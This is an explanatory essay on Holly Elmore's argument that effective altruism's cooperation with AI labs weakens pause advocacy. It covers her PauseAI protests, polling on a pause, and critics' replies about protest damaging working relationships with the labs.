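# Holly Elmore's objection to effective altruism's cooperation with AI labs

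## Inside game, outside game and Elmore's turn to protest in 2023

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, was an early source of money and staff for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Many people who entered AI safety through EA went on to work for, advise or test models for the labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 Holly Elmore, an EA organiser for years, has argued that this closeness weakens public advocacy and any attempt to halt development. Her critics reply that outside pressure would make the labs stop cooperating with safety researchers. The dispute reflects a distinction that campaigners draw between an inside game and an outside game.

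Elmore has a PhD in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she organised for EA from 2014 to 2020. She then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in EA. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she told the interviewer Michaël Trazzi that she had heard about AI risk for some ten years but did no work on it until April 2023. By July of that year she had left her job to campaign for a moratorium. She later founded PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for a halt to AI development, and was still its executive director when she appeared on Berkeley Talks' *An evolutionary biologist makes the case for pausing AI* in February 2026. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for donations from around the end of 2025, she wrote that she no longer considered herself an effective altruist.

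### Where the line runs

Elmore uses "inside game" to mean working within the system one wants to change, such as by taking a job at an AI company, and "outside game" to mean putting pressure on it from outside, such as by protesting. Under one of her posts, a reader quoted a different definition from Chloe Cockburn, who used to lead criminal justice reform work at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to EA (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Cockburn's inside game includes everyone who seeks change from within government or another elite structure. She divides the outside game into mobilisation, a burst of activity that brings out as many people as possible, and structure organising, the slow building of a membership with leaders, training and defined roles.

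Elmore distinguishes inside game from outside game by the target, while Cockburn distinguishes them by whether power comes from position or from numbers. These definitions can classify the same act in opposite ways. One reader had offered a coup as the extreme case of outside game, but the reader who quoted Cockburn remarked that a coup looks very much like inside game under her wording.

Asking a senator to regulate a lab is outside pressure if the system in question is the lab, but it belongs to the inside game if the system is the government, because the meeting goes through ordinary channels. Elmore's readers disagreed about this case. In 2024, when PauseAI US had begun to lobby Congress, she called its lobbying more "outside" than that of other AI safety groups because its authority came from grassroots supporters, while theirs came from prestige or expense.

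The same test helps classify evaluators, who examine a lab's models for dangerous abilities under an agreement with the lab. They are formally outsiders, but the lab can refuse them access to its models, data and staff. Elmore (2023) reported in a funding proposal that several people had told her they were afraid to do things the companies disliked, in case the companies stopped cooperating with their organisation or with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that evaluated models. An evaluator that depends on a lab's cooperation in this way is playing the inside game. A government inspector running identical tests would not be, because the inspector would have a statutory right of entry.

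An employee who argues with managers is playing the inside game. Taking the same complaint to a newspaper or a legislature is outside game, because it brings in people the managers do not control, though the employee may soon lose the job. A person's position in an institution is therefore a poor guide to which game they are playing. Their source of leverage is a more useful one, since the inside game needs the institution's consent, while the outside game works by making refusal damaging to the institution.

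### Why AI safety stayed inside

Elmore grants that the field's preference for the inside game once made sense. She told The Inside View that people in AI safety had long assumed the public wouldn't engage with the issue. They expected that anyone who raised it would look crazy to politicians and lose whatever influence they had. That left them with solving the technical problem themselves and influencing the people building AI, and the field organized itself around those two tasks for at least ten years.

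Training and temperament also discouraged protest. The field had trained its people for technical research, or for policy research that nobody expected a government to enact directly. Elmore thought many people in technology found protest embarrassing, or saw it as something a clever person avoids by making enough money or doing a backroom deal.

Her own experience was in animal welfare, where The Humane League runs campaigns that get food companies to adopt reforms such as larger cages, while PETA and Direct Action Everywhere publicly state the strongest version of their beliefs. Effective altruists who joined the animal cause found others already doing the outspoken advocacy and, sensibly in her view, did quieter work. They then took the same approach to AI safety, where nobody was doing the outspoken advocacy and, Elmore wrote, "the neglected position is the vanguard".

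The belief that the public could not be reached did not last beyond 2023, but wariness of the public did. Three years later, some people still feared what the public might do if it listened. Katja Grace, a researcher who has long argued for slowing AI down, wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that some people think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" with unpredictable effects once awake.

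### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Elmore later recalled on PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* that a computer could not talk naturally to her before and now it could, and said that people needed little background to be struck by the change. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

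The labs carried on, but Elmore thought the letter was extremely effective because respected people had signed on to its demand and the companies had to answer for themselves in public. She traces her own organisation to the letter. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, she says that after the letter she saw a way to help "that wasn't being tried".

YouGov surveyed American adults in the week after the letter and found that 58–61% supported a pause on AI research, depending on how it framed the question. Rethink Priorities replicated the poll and found 51% support. A poll in late August found 58% support for a six-month pause. Another August survey, by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, found that 82% wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI and 76% worried about extinction risks from it. Campaign for AI Safety reported that a British poll that autumn,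 by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, found 60% in favour of a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

Elmore mainly needed these figures to refute the idea that the public could not understand the issue, and they were enough for that. They are weaker evidence that people would act. The late-August question concerned a six-month pause, far less than Elmore was about to demand, and agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. One of her readers pointed out that almost half of American adults will tell a pollster they support a ban on factory farming, and saw no sign that AI ranked high among the issues that decide votes. Another reader answered that the farming result was unusually fragile, since replications had brought support down to about 15%. The pause poll held up much better, with support falling seven to ten points when Rethink Priorities repeated it. No poll had measured how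 many of those supporters would write to a senator or join a street protest.

### Debate Week and what Elmore means by a pause

By September 2023 the question was pressing enough that the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, organised an AI Pause Debate Week. It was due to open on 16 September with posts by David Manheim on how a pause would work, Nora Belrose on its risks and Thomas Larsen proposing a specific policy, followed by one more post a day. The listed contributors included researchers from Epoch AI, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an anonymous employee of a major lab.

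Readers noticed early on that the debate was mostly about whether a pause would be good, and hardly about whether to campaign for one. Elmore's post took up the second question. She argued that AI safety was using only half of the available tactics and neglecting the half the public found easiest to understand. In her view, advocates' job was to show what people wanted and why (the spirit of the law, as she put it), while legislatures and specialists worked out the letter. "Pause AI" suited that job because it was short and hard to misread in a harmful way, whereas "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. She also warned that the field was already too friendly to the labs, while some readers worried that an adversarial campaign would spoil relations with companies and lawmakers.

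Elmore defines a pause as a global and indefinite halt to developing more capable AI until it is safe to proceed. The halt would cover training runs that use significantly more resources than existing models required. Ideally, it would rest on an international treaty, with nuclear non-proliferation as the precedent. The pause could be permanent. She told The Inside View that if fifty years went by without progress on safety, it would seem clearer that stopping was right. When the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the contributors' positions for his summary of the debate, she asked him to put her under "stop" because of how he had divided the categories, though she prefers the word "pause".

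Other people used "pause" for different proposals. The open letter asked for a halt of at least six months, and Alexander reported that the organisers could find nobody to defend that version. A "surgical" pause would begin just before AI became dangerous and last about as long as the leading developers' head start over their rivals. A conditional pause would take effect only when a model reached a set level of danger in tests. Elmore objects to any plan that relies on good timing. She says that nobody knows when AI will become dangerous, and that anyone who did would already have solved much of the problem.

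The choice between these versions of a pause is linked to the choice between the inside and outside games. A conditional pause depends on tests, so somebody must have access to the models and stay on good terms with the labs that own them, at least until a government compels the labs to provide access. An indefinite pause depends on governments being willing to forbid the training itself, and for that a campaigner needs the support of voters more than access to the labs.

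### The first protests

On 29 September 2023 Elmore led her first protest, which drew about 25 people to Meta's office in San Francisco. The protesters objected to Meta publishing the weights of its models, which they called "irreversible proliferation"; they were not asking for a pause. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safety measures. According to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), Elmore picked Meta because it planned to keep releasing weights when other top labs did not. The protest started at four in the afternoon so that the protesters could talk to employees on their way home.

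Elmore's call, *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, described Meta's models as "fundamentally unsafe". One reader objected that this would make safety advocates look like alarmists, since existing models were far less dangerous than the ones advocates feared. Elmore stood by the description. But she wrote "I am learning!" and dropped a second charge, that Meta's models were not truly open source, after readers took it as a demand for more openness.

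Another reader thought Elmore was protesting against the wrong company. This reader argued that three other labs were racing harder towards superhuman AI, and that EA disliked Meta more only because those three had hired people from EA. That is one commenter's suspicion, but few safety researchers had a working relationship with Meta to lose, so a protest there was at most a mild test of the critics' fear.

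The Meta protest was not the first AI safety protest in the United States, though Elmore later wondered whether it had been. PauseAI, the international campaign that began in Europe, has eleven entries from May to August 2023 in its list of past events, including one at OpenAI in San Francisco and one at the United Nations in New York. The list marks the Meta protest as "not officially PauseAI". The earlier protests drew fewer than ten people each, according to a reply under Elmore's call. Hers drew more press interest than she had expected, including a report in *IEEE Spectrum* that was excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*. She suspected that many of the journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta.

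Her second protest was part of an international day of action on 21 October, ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *TOMORROW* (2023), Elmore announced protests at seven locations in six countries, from Ottawa to Melbourne. This time the protesters demanded something close to a pause. They wanted governments to prevent companies from building a superintelligence, restrictions to apply before training starts, and companies to say openly that they would support a pause in principle. The organisers' post promoting the event, *The International PauseAI Protest* (2023), listed as an open question whether protests use up political capital that could otherwise help gain influence inside labs and government.

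In San Francisco, 30 to 40 people turned up. One participant guessed that two or three thousand passers-by had noticed the protest over its two hours, and that he already knew about 80% of the protesters from the local EA, rationalist and AI alignment circles. The outside game still consisted mostly of insiders. Elmore put the cost at around $2,000, not counting her salary, but the same participant thought it was closer to $10,000 or more if everyone's time was included.

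The October protest also got less coverage than she had hoped. She guessed that reporters saw no clear conflict in a crowd gathered in a park to address a summit on another continent, but would see one in a protest outside a company's door. She chose OpenAI for the next protest, in February 2024. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched through London past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in what PauseAI (2026) called the largest AI safety protest to date.

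## Why Elmore thinks closeness to labs weakens advocacy

Elmore has made her case against closeness to the labs over three years of posts, comments and interviews. It comes down to four premises:

1. The labs do not need EA, so the influence that EA hopes to gain by cooperating will not come.
2. Jobs, friendships and status at the labs change what safety people believe and say.
3. Safety staff at the labs confuse the public, who infer that the danger cannot be serious.
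4. Funders and career advisers pass the bias on, so public advocacy lacks money and people.

Most of this was already in her Debate Week post of September 2023, but she drew a much milder conclusion from it then than she does now.

### What EA gets for its cooperation

In that post Elmore predicted that safety people would keep choosing strategies that help the labs, and that much of the influence they expected in return would never arrive. In her view, the companies did not need EA and had little reason beyond kindness to do what it wanted. "We should not be entrusting our future to Sam Altman's beneficence," she wrote, referring to OpenAI's chief executive. By 2026 she had an example from another lab. Shapira interviewed her about her quarrels with people in the field in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She recalled that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had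 argued to her for conditional commitments during Debate Week. By her count, Anthropic had since dropped its commitments twice.

This premise conflicts with Elmore's own view that the labs want something from EA. In a Forum comment, she called EA's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". The company has long had links to the movement. According to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give to charity that began in EA. Elmore has also counted on the ability of hard-to-replace researchers to make demands of their employers. She told The Inside View that her February 2024 protest at OpenAI would be aimed at its employees, and that a little stigma might make it harder for the company to hire. Two years later she told Shapira that some of Anthropic's decisions looked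 to her like attempts to appease its staff.

The premise holds in a narrower form. A lab needs the work of particular people but not the approval of the movement they came from, and even those people have little leverage if they would never leave.

### What a lab job does to belief and speech

Elmore calls the second danger capture, in which people who set out to influence an industry come to share its views or serve its interests. In 2023 she listed ideas she thought safety people had adopted from the companies. One was that AI would turn out safe because other technologies had. Another was that only the labs' own technology could solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what people actually want. She told The Inside View that it seemed "very convenient" for the labs that safety people now believed in building a model first and testing it afterwards. She asked listeners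 to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating and going to the same parties.

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told anyone who expected to influence a lab by working there that they were "deluded". A reader of the post supported this by arguing that people overestimate their influence on others and underestimate others' influence on them, yet influence given and received must balance across any group, so they cannot all be net influencers. This doesn't establish who changes whom, but a few newcomers are unlikely to influence a large company more than it influences them. A former OpenAI employee, replying to another of Elmore's comments, wrote that peer pressure, money and status strongly affected even people who thought themselves immune.

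A job might change what people believe, or only what they say in public. In 2023, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe reported that many people told them privately that they wanted AI progress to stop, but argued publicly for something milder so that others would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying. A commenter objected that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another suspected that many of the accused didn't hold the view they were supposedly hiding. Elmore's premise doesn't require dishonesty, because advocates of a pause lose the support of people who keep quiet about it even for honest tactical reasons.

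Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave the most careful answer when he was about to take such a job. He left Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) granted that people are "quite epistemically permeable", that the company might be an echo chamber, and that salary and equity could distort his judgement. He had published his main views on AI before joining, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed and to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. A commenter on LessWrong asked why he would take equity at all, when his own evaluation might one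 day suggest that a model was unsafe to deploy.

Carlsmith's case also fits another explanation. He already thought Anthropic did more good than harm before he started working there. If the people who apply to labs already think this way, lab staff will hold lab-friendly views even if nobody has changed their mind. Distinguishing capture from selection would require tracking the same people's views from before they joined, and Elmore mostly offers her impressions of people she knows.

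### What the public infers

Elmore argued in 2023 that most people find it strange that anyone would help build a dangerous technology in order to protect the world from it. She thought they may decide that the safety staff are insincere, or that they want to bend regulation in their employers' favour. A few months later she told The Inside View that people who saw safety researchers "so in bed with the companies" wondered whether those researchers really thought AI was dangerous.

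Some critics of AI safety do reason this way. A commenter on the post by Leahy and Gabe noted that Dario Amodei had implied a 10–25% chance of doom in a podcast but had said nothing like that in his Senate testimony. The commenter wrote that outsiders who notice such mismatches conclude that the talk of extinction is a marketing strategy.

Elmore's own evidence about the wider public counts against her claim. The August 2023 poll she cited found most American adults worried about extinction, although safety researchers had been working at the labs for years. She also told The Inside View that the passers-by she talks to at protests know more about the issue than she expects, and that most quickly get the point. Perhaps closeness to the labs leaves people worried but in no hurry, which a poll on extinction risk would not measure, but that is a weaker claim than hers.

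Insiders may also be able to warn the public more effectively than outsiders. Carlsmith thinks labs are unusually well placed to provide credible evidence of danger. He acknowledged that his new job might lead people to trust Anthropic too much, and he wrote his post partly to correct this. In it he gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. But the post is long, and far more people will hear about his job than will read his reservations.

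### Careers, money and Open Philanthropy

Elmore thinks EA's institutions teach the same habits to people who have never worked at a lab. One institution she criticises is 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers. According to the *Selling out* post, its early advice was to join a lab mainly to make safety discoveries that universities lacked the resources for. Elmore wrote elsewhere that, in practice, "working at a frontier lab is the attractor" for people who train in safety research, because so much of the research depends on the labs. A critic quoted in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked 80,000 Hours whether its recommendations lent the labs its reputation for doing good. Another objected that 80,000 Hours promoted lab jobs outside safety as career steps.

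Her best evidence on funding is first-hand testimony from her old job at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and it doesn't flatter her. She wrote in *You can just leave EA* that Open Philanthropy dictated what research such think tanks did and whether they could share it. She said that pleasing the funder was a huge concern there and that it affected how clearly she could think.

Elmore's most serious charge concerns Open Philanthropy's refusal in 2023 to explore a pause. In her donation appeal at the end of 2025, she alleged that the funder had given her nonsensical reasons and had lied to her because it served Anthropic's interests. She told Shapira that she had approached it in the usual way, by raising a possible new cause area, as she had done before for other people. It paid for brief studies of all sorts of odd causes, so she could not see why it would exclude this one. She says she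 later learned that people at Open Philanthropy privately called Anthropic "our player".

Open Philanthropy and Anthropic had close ties. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* reports that Dario Amodei was once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a group house with Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He helped run Open Philanthropy through July 2023, according to its post *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, and later joined Anthropic.

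That is a conflict of interest by any ordinary definition, but it doesn't show why the funder said no. Elmore inferred the motive afterwards, from reasons she found weak and a phrase she reports without naming who used it. A grantmaker might also turn down pause advocacy because it doubts that protest works. One Forum commenter pointed out that a refusal can mean the funder strongly opposes a project, that the project fell just short of the bar, or anything in between.

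Elmore still had funding despite the refusal. She names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on large-scale risks, and the Future of Life Institute among PauseAI US's backers. When the same commenter mentioned the group's fundraising challenges, she replied that its funding was probably more diverse and robust than that of most EA charities. With a staff of three, the group projected a yearly budget of $440,000 and wanted to raise $1 million in 2026.

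Elmore has a stronger complaint about participation. She wrote that EAs stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause. But one participant estimated that most of the small crowd at her October 2023 protest came from EA and neighbouring circles.

### From "half the tactics" to "wake up and quit"

In September 2023 Elmore wanted AI safety to add an outside game of public pressure to its existing inside game of working with the labs. Her proposal did not call for safety researchers to resign. She modeled it on how animal groups treat the meat producer Tyson. The Good Food Institute celebrates Tyson's investment in a clean-meat startup, while the Humane League attacks the company on social media. With enough public pressure, she suggested, the labs might beg ARC to evaluate their models.

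In January 2024 she told The Inside View that people who are really concerned about AI safety do not work with the labs. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman two months earlier, and she had seen the company's safety staff join in posting that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". This looked cultish to her, and she doubted that the staff knew why the board had acted. She also thought the field would lose little if such people left, because she didn't believe their work could make AI fundamentally safe. Even so, she imagined using her next protest to tell OpenAI's employees that they could leave or "agitate from within".

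In April 2025, Elmore told lab employees to "Wake up and quit." In a later farewell post to the Forum, she called it hypocritical to tell people they couldn't change a lab from within while she was still trying to change EA from within.

Carlsmith was a difficult case for this view because he agreed with much of it. He wrote that no lab had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try. Elmore publicly responded "Sellout" and called his post "grade A cope". In Elmore's *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, the journalist Mordechai Rorvig says he had felt some understanding for Carlsmith until her reply made him ask whether he was being too forgiving. A reader there asked whether she had explained the accusation anywhere.

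Elmore explained her objection to Shapira in 2026. Carlsmith had gone through the reasons against joining Anthropic and then joined, and she did not think that listing objections excused him from acting on them. She also guessed that he found the work too exciting to miss, though he had given other reasons. He thought the world would be worse without Anthropic, and that his own job could do good even if the company did harm. He also argued that a pause would give time for safety research that somebody still has to do, and that labs can help restrain AI development, for example by supporting regulation. Elmore calls arguments like his first one "the Anthropic defense". She says people claim they had to do it because the alternative was worse, and they get to make up the alternative. As a compromise, Shapira proposed that recruits insist on the right to say publicly that somebody should stop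 their employer.

Elmore's beliefs in 2023 support the advice "do not work at the labs" only if working there does harm, by capturing insiders and confusing the public. A shortage of campaigners is a reason for the next recruit to campaign, but not for insiders to leave. Her premise that labs will not grant influence would make insiders' jobs useless, but not harmful. If those harms are real and the benefit is close to zero, then insiders should quit. But in 2023 Elmore expected outside pressure to make inside work more valuable. To keep that expectation and still tell everyone to leave, she has to believe that capture is reliable enough for insiders to waste any opening the campaigners create, a claim that can only be tested against the labs' record.

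Elmore has a better argument for the same conclusion. She told The Inside View that she knew people at OpenAI who would never have taken the job if it had carried a social stigma. On this view, a norm against lab jobs puts outside pressure on the labs by making hiring harder, and it can work even if some insiders would have kept their independence. But it works only if the labs depend on recruits who care what the AI safety community thinks of them, which is in tension with her claim that the labs don't need EA.

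### The Forum's objections

Readers have answered Elmore's attacks on EA with a survey. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, a Forum user asked what should happen to AI development and received 39 votes. The results were:

| Position | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI (AI that matches people across the board) | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause at a particular event or threshold | 21% |
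| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate in a safer US lab | 5% |

The poll had so few votes that 5% is two people, and its author warned that the sample could be badly biased. About 30 voters in *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, on the rationalist site LessWrong, also leaned towards a global pause now or soon.

The figures rebut the idea that most EAs want to speed AI up, but they are weaker evidence against Elmore's actual complaint. In the same Forum poll, 67–74% of the 27 voters thought it acceptable for individuals to work at a lab in some capacity, and about half of those accepted work on making the models more capable. Elmore objects to exactly this combination of broad support for a pause and broad acceptance of lab jobs. The poll also reveals little about who holds power. When a commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* claimed that most of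 EA's money and influence was on the side of racing to superintelligence "safely", the person who ran the poll cited the results but allowed that they might not represent money, power or influence. Elmore had made a similar distinction in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* in June 2025, writing that EAs in other countries might not support the companies, but they were not the people letting her down in the Bay Area and Washington.

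Another reader thought the dispute was more mundane than Elmore made it sound. In the reader's view, people naturally differ widely on questions as uncertain as how well a pause movement would do, how much useful safety work is possible inside labs and how likely catastrophe is. Elmore answered that people's estimates already contain EA's assumptions. She said EAs give technical research credit for every small improvement but count PauseAI as a failure unless it wins a full international pause, even though a campaign that falls short can still widen the range of positions people treat as acceptable to discuss. The reader denied holding that double standard, said a large movement would be a big win even without a pause, and asked what PauseAI's wins and costs had been so far.

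Elmore had already written, in the post under discussion, that EAs used demands for rigour to avoid thinking about whether a pause was right. She may be right about some of them. But she was also asking for $1 million, and a donor undecided between protest and research needs some figures to compare. Anyone who defends lab jobs by the influence they bring needs figures too.

Readers most often complained that she generalises. "I am literally donating to PauseAI," one protested, and another had given it $30,000. Several said they didn't want to work at a lab. In *You can just leave EA*, Elmore replied that a core community controls EA's money and sets its trends, and that people who benefit from the name should share responsibility for what is done under it. She suggested that if they have to keep distinguishing themselves from other EAs, the label may not fit. In another comment, she called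 the average EA "complicit in the safetywashing of OpenAI and Anthropic", meaning that they help the labs look safer than they are.

Elmore (2025) restated the point in *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists* as an imaginary Forum exchange from 1858. A man whose uncle owns slaves complains that an abolitionist is lumping everyone together, and the abolitionist asks whether he is going to oppose his uncle. That is also a fair question for an EA who thinks the labs are dangerous but says nothing, and the reader who gave $30,000 had already answered it.

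## The reply that protest damages working relationships, and Elmore's answers

People who did not criticise the labs in public often had a strategic reason. From April 2023, many of them told Elmore that whatever one person did in the name of AI safety would reflect on everyone in the field. The fear she heard most was that the companies would stop cooperating. Some of these people shared her aims, and she told The Inside View that many organisations assumed to oppose a pause did not oppose one. But she said people warned her that confronting the labs would hurt some other group that needed to stay on good terms with them. They suggested she wait for a "warning shot", an accident alarming enough to rouse the public. She answered that lasting movements need organisers in place beforehand, and that the first such accident might be so catastrophic that it left no chance to respond.

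The reply rests on three premises:

1. The labs treat safety people as one group.
2. When some of that group turn hostile, the labs cooperate less with all of it.
3. The cooperation lost is worth more than the pressure gained.

Elmore half accepts the first. She wrote in 2023 that it seemed possible, and that it may have been truer when the community was small and the idea of AI risk was fringe. She denies the second because of what she saw in animal advocacy, and the third because she expects little from the labs anyway. When a Forum user warned her in 2025 that asking for a pause too early might alienate people who would have supported one later, she said the AI industry and EA were pretending they would "withdraw support that we actually never had". But she had no evidence of how an AI lab behaves towards safety researchers after a protest. In 2023 her critics had none either, and both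 sides argued mostly from comparisons.

### The alliance with the labs

In 2022 Scott Alexander asked his readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked this way. Elmore later used much the same comparison as an accusation. Alexander also found the arrangement odd, but he ended up defending it.

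Alexander began his defence with what the alliance provided. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work and gave them the latest models. They were also listening to proposals for stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and might help to draft regulation. The field also needed to recruit from the wider body of AI researchers, who were neutral or friendly. He feared that if safety people declared war on AI research, those researchers would come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

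He also thought that a campaign of shame would mostly hurt the companies that could be shamed, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that firms that cared less about safety would take the lead. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a delay of thirty years instead of four might change the answer.

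Katja Grace replied that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022). Alexander had framed the choice as cooperating with the labs or defecting against them, and Grace objected to the moral charge in the word "defecting". She argued that many AI researchers agree that AI could be catastrophic and don't want to destroy the world, so pressing for caution is a way of cooperating with them. Campaigning doesn't violate their rights either, she argued, because they have no right to endanger everyone else. If the labs might retaliate, she wrote, people should call that "we might get punished" and not "we shouldn't defect". She worried that talk of betrayal would itself make the labs feel betrayed, much as someone who described every evening with friends as cheating would upset their partner.

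Grace also doubted that the careful labs needed to stay ahead. In one of her models, a rival puts all its effort into building AI faster, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half the benefit of your safety work carries over to the rival. Your best choice is still to put all your effort into safety, even though this cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. She didn't think the models were very good, but they were enough to show that "we must stay ahead" needs an argument.

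Grace's answer rebuts the moral complaint but not the prediction that protest will damage working relationships, because a lab can punish people who have done nothing wrong. She also suggested that even if the AI safety community had to stay friendly with the labs, somebody outside it could push for a slowdown. This was not much help to Elmore in 2023, because she and most of her early protesters came from the same circles as the labs' safety staff. By February 2024 Elmore was insisting that PauseAI US was not an EA organisation and did not need EA's approval, which is the separation that Grace's suggestion requires.

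### Tyson, ARC and the moderate's advantage

A reader of Elmore's Debate Week post thought the politics of AI was going surprisingly well and wanted to protect that progress. The reader cited sensible comments from Congress, Ursula von der Leyen's mention of extinction risk in the European Parliament, and Britain's preparations for its summit. The reader asked whether Microsoft executives would still have signed the 2023 statement, which said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, if protests had begun six months earlier.

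The order of events in spring 2023 is weak evidence against the worry that protest damages working relationships, though nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The open letter demanding a six-month halt came out in March, and leaders of the main labs still signed the extinction statement in May. But a letter with eminent signatories is much less confrontational than a crowd outside a lab's office.

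Elmore's main answer came from the animal movement, where she had seldom heard anyone worry that radicals would make things harder for moderates. If anything, she wrote, radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get into institutions. Social scientists call this a positive radical flank effect. Meat companies such as Tyson, praised by one group and attacked by another, agree to reforms when doing so is better for them than the alternative. Several people had told Elmore they would rather build "a Humane League for AI" than hold protests. She pointed out that the Humane League holds protests. It also works alongside groups like Direct Action Everywhere, whose members might break into a farm at night and film what they find.

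Two readers with experience of the same movement remembered it differently. One had often heard people worry that radicals would backfire, and had met people who would not listen to arguments about animal welfare because a vegan had once sworn at them. The other had campaigned for a ban on fur farming, and neutral or sympathetic acquaintances often said they disliked "our" tactics, meaning paint on coats and animals let out of cages. The campaigner's organisation had never used those tactics. This is an example of the first premise, though among the public rather than inside a company, which has more reason to learn which group is which.

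The comparison has a weakness that these readers did not raise. The Humane League needs only a policy change from Tyson, but a safety researcher who studies a lab's unreleased models needs the lab's ongoing permission, which the lab can withdraw.

Elmore's suggestion that public pressure would have labs begging ARC for evaluations addresses this directly. In 2023 a lab that let ARC test a model was doing it a favour and could stop. If voters distrusted the labs, a lab would need a clean report from an outsider, and the evaluator would be doing the favour. This is plausible, but a lab that wants to reassure the public has a reason to pick a lenient evaluator and to avoid anyone it associates with the protesters. Such pressure helps a strict evaluator only if the public can tell strict from lenient, or if a law takes the choice of evaluator away from the lab.

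The reader who had met people put off by a swearing vegan also distinguished considerate outside pressure, which Martin Luther King often used, from hostile pressure. The argument tends to conflate the two, but its second premise is only about hostility. Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and said she would be relieved if they kept working. She would not rule out nonviolent hostility, because she believed it sometimes works where nothing else does. She wrote that people think they hate PETA even as their views move in PETA's direction. She also thought EA should stop seeing the labs as firms doing a legitimate job and see their conduct as aggressive and reckless. One reader replied that this left them more worried.

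### Safety work for show

The anonymous lab researcher who wrote for Debate Week argued against public pressure on grounds that don't depend on people at the labs resenting it. The researcher did not oppose stopping AI development as such, and tentatively ranked a permanent, well-coordinated ban among the best outcomes, but considered it unrealistic. The researcher thought quiet advocacy inside labs and to policymakers was good and already working, while advocacy to the public would probably fail and would cause problems if it succeeded.

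A lab under public pressure does the safety work that the public can see and like. The researcher called this Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The best alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so labs would do less of it, and in the extreme case compliance and public relations departments would replace the safety teams. The researcher reported that labs already considered how people worried about extinction would react when choosing some of their public statements. Governments might make the same mistake. If the public turned against RLHF, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, heavy rules on it might push labs towards having AI systems improve themselves, which the researcher thought much more dangerous.

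The prediction here, that labs will respond to pressure eagerly but to the wrong audience, differs from the one in the second premise, that they will withdraw. Both could happen in different labs, but a critic who relies on both should explain when to expect each.

The researcher knew Elmore's argument for combining inside and outside games, and agreed that a "bad cop" who rouses the public can help a "good cop" who negotiates the details. But the researcher expected this to work only where the right policy is fairly obvious, which it isn't in alignment.

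For governments, the best answer is Grace's argument that obstruction doesn't need discernment. Regulators who barely understand an industry slow it down all the time, usually without meaning to, because hindering an industry takes far less knowledge than making it run well. That argument suits a campaign whose demand is "stop", but it doesn't address the risk to research inside the labs. There Elmore has to rely on her view that this research was never going to make AI safe. The researcher thought the best alignment work happened in the labs, and said that this risk alone was enough to decide against public campaigns. Elmore and the researcher disagree far more about the value of lab safety work than about how labs react to protest.

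Richard Ngo, who disclosed that he then worked at OpenAI, raised the same worry about people rather than companies. He described two possible futures for AI safety. In the first, the AI safety community knows the most about the newest models, so talented young researchers keep coming to talk and build things. When the public eventually demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to staff the new institutions. In the second, the community comes to resemble environmentalism, with a wider reach and fewer experts. Visiting researchers are told they are "worse than Hitler", which Ngo said had happened to a friend of his. Activists obstruct useful alignment work as some environmentalists obstruct nuclear power, and the resulting laws are full of loopholes.

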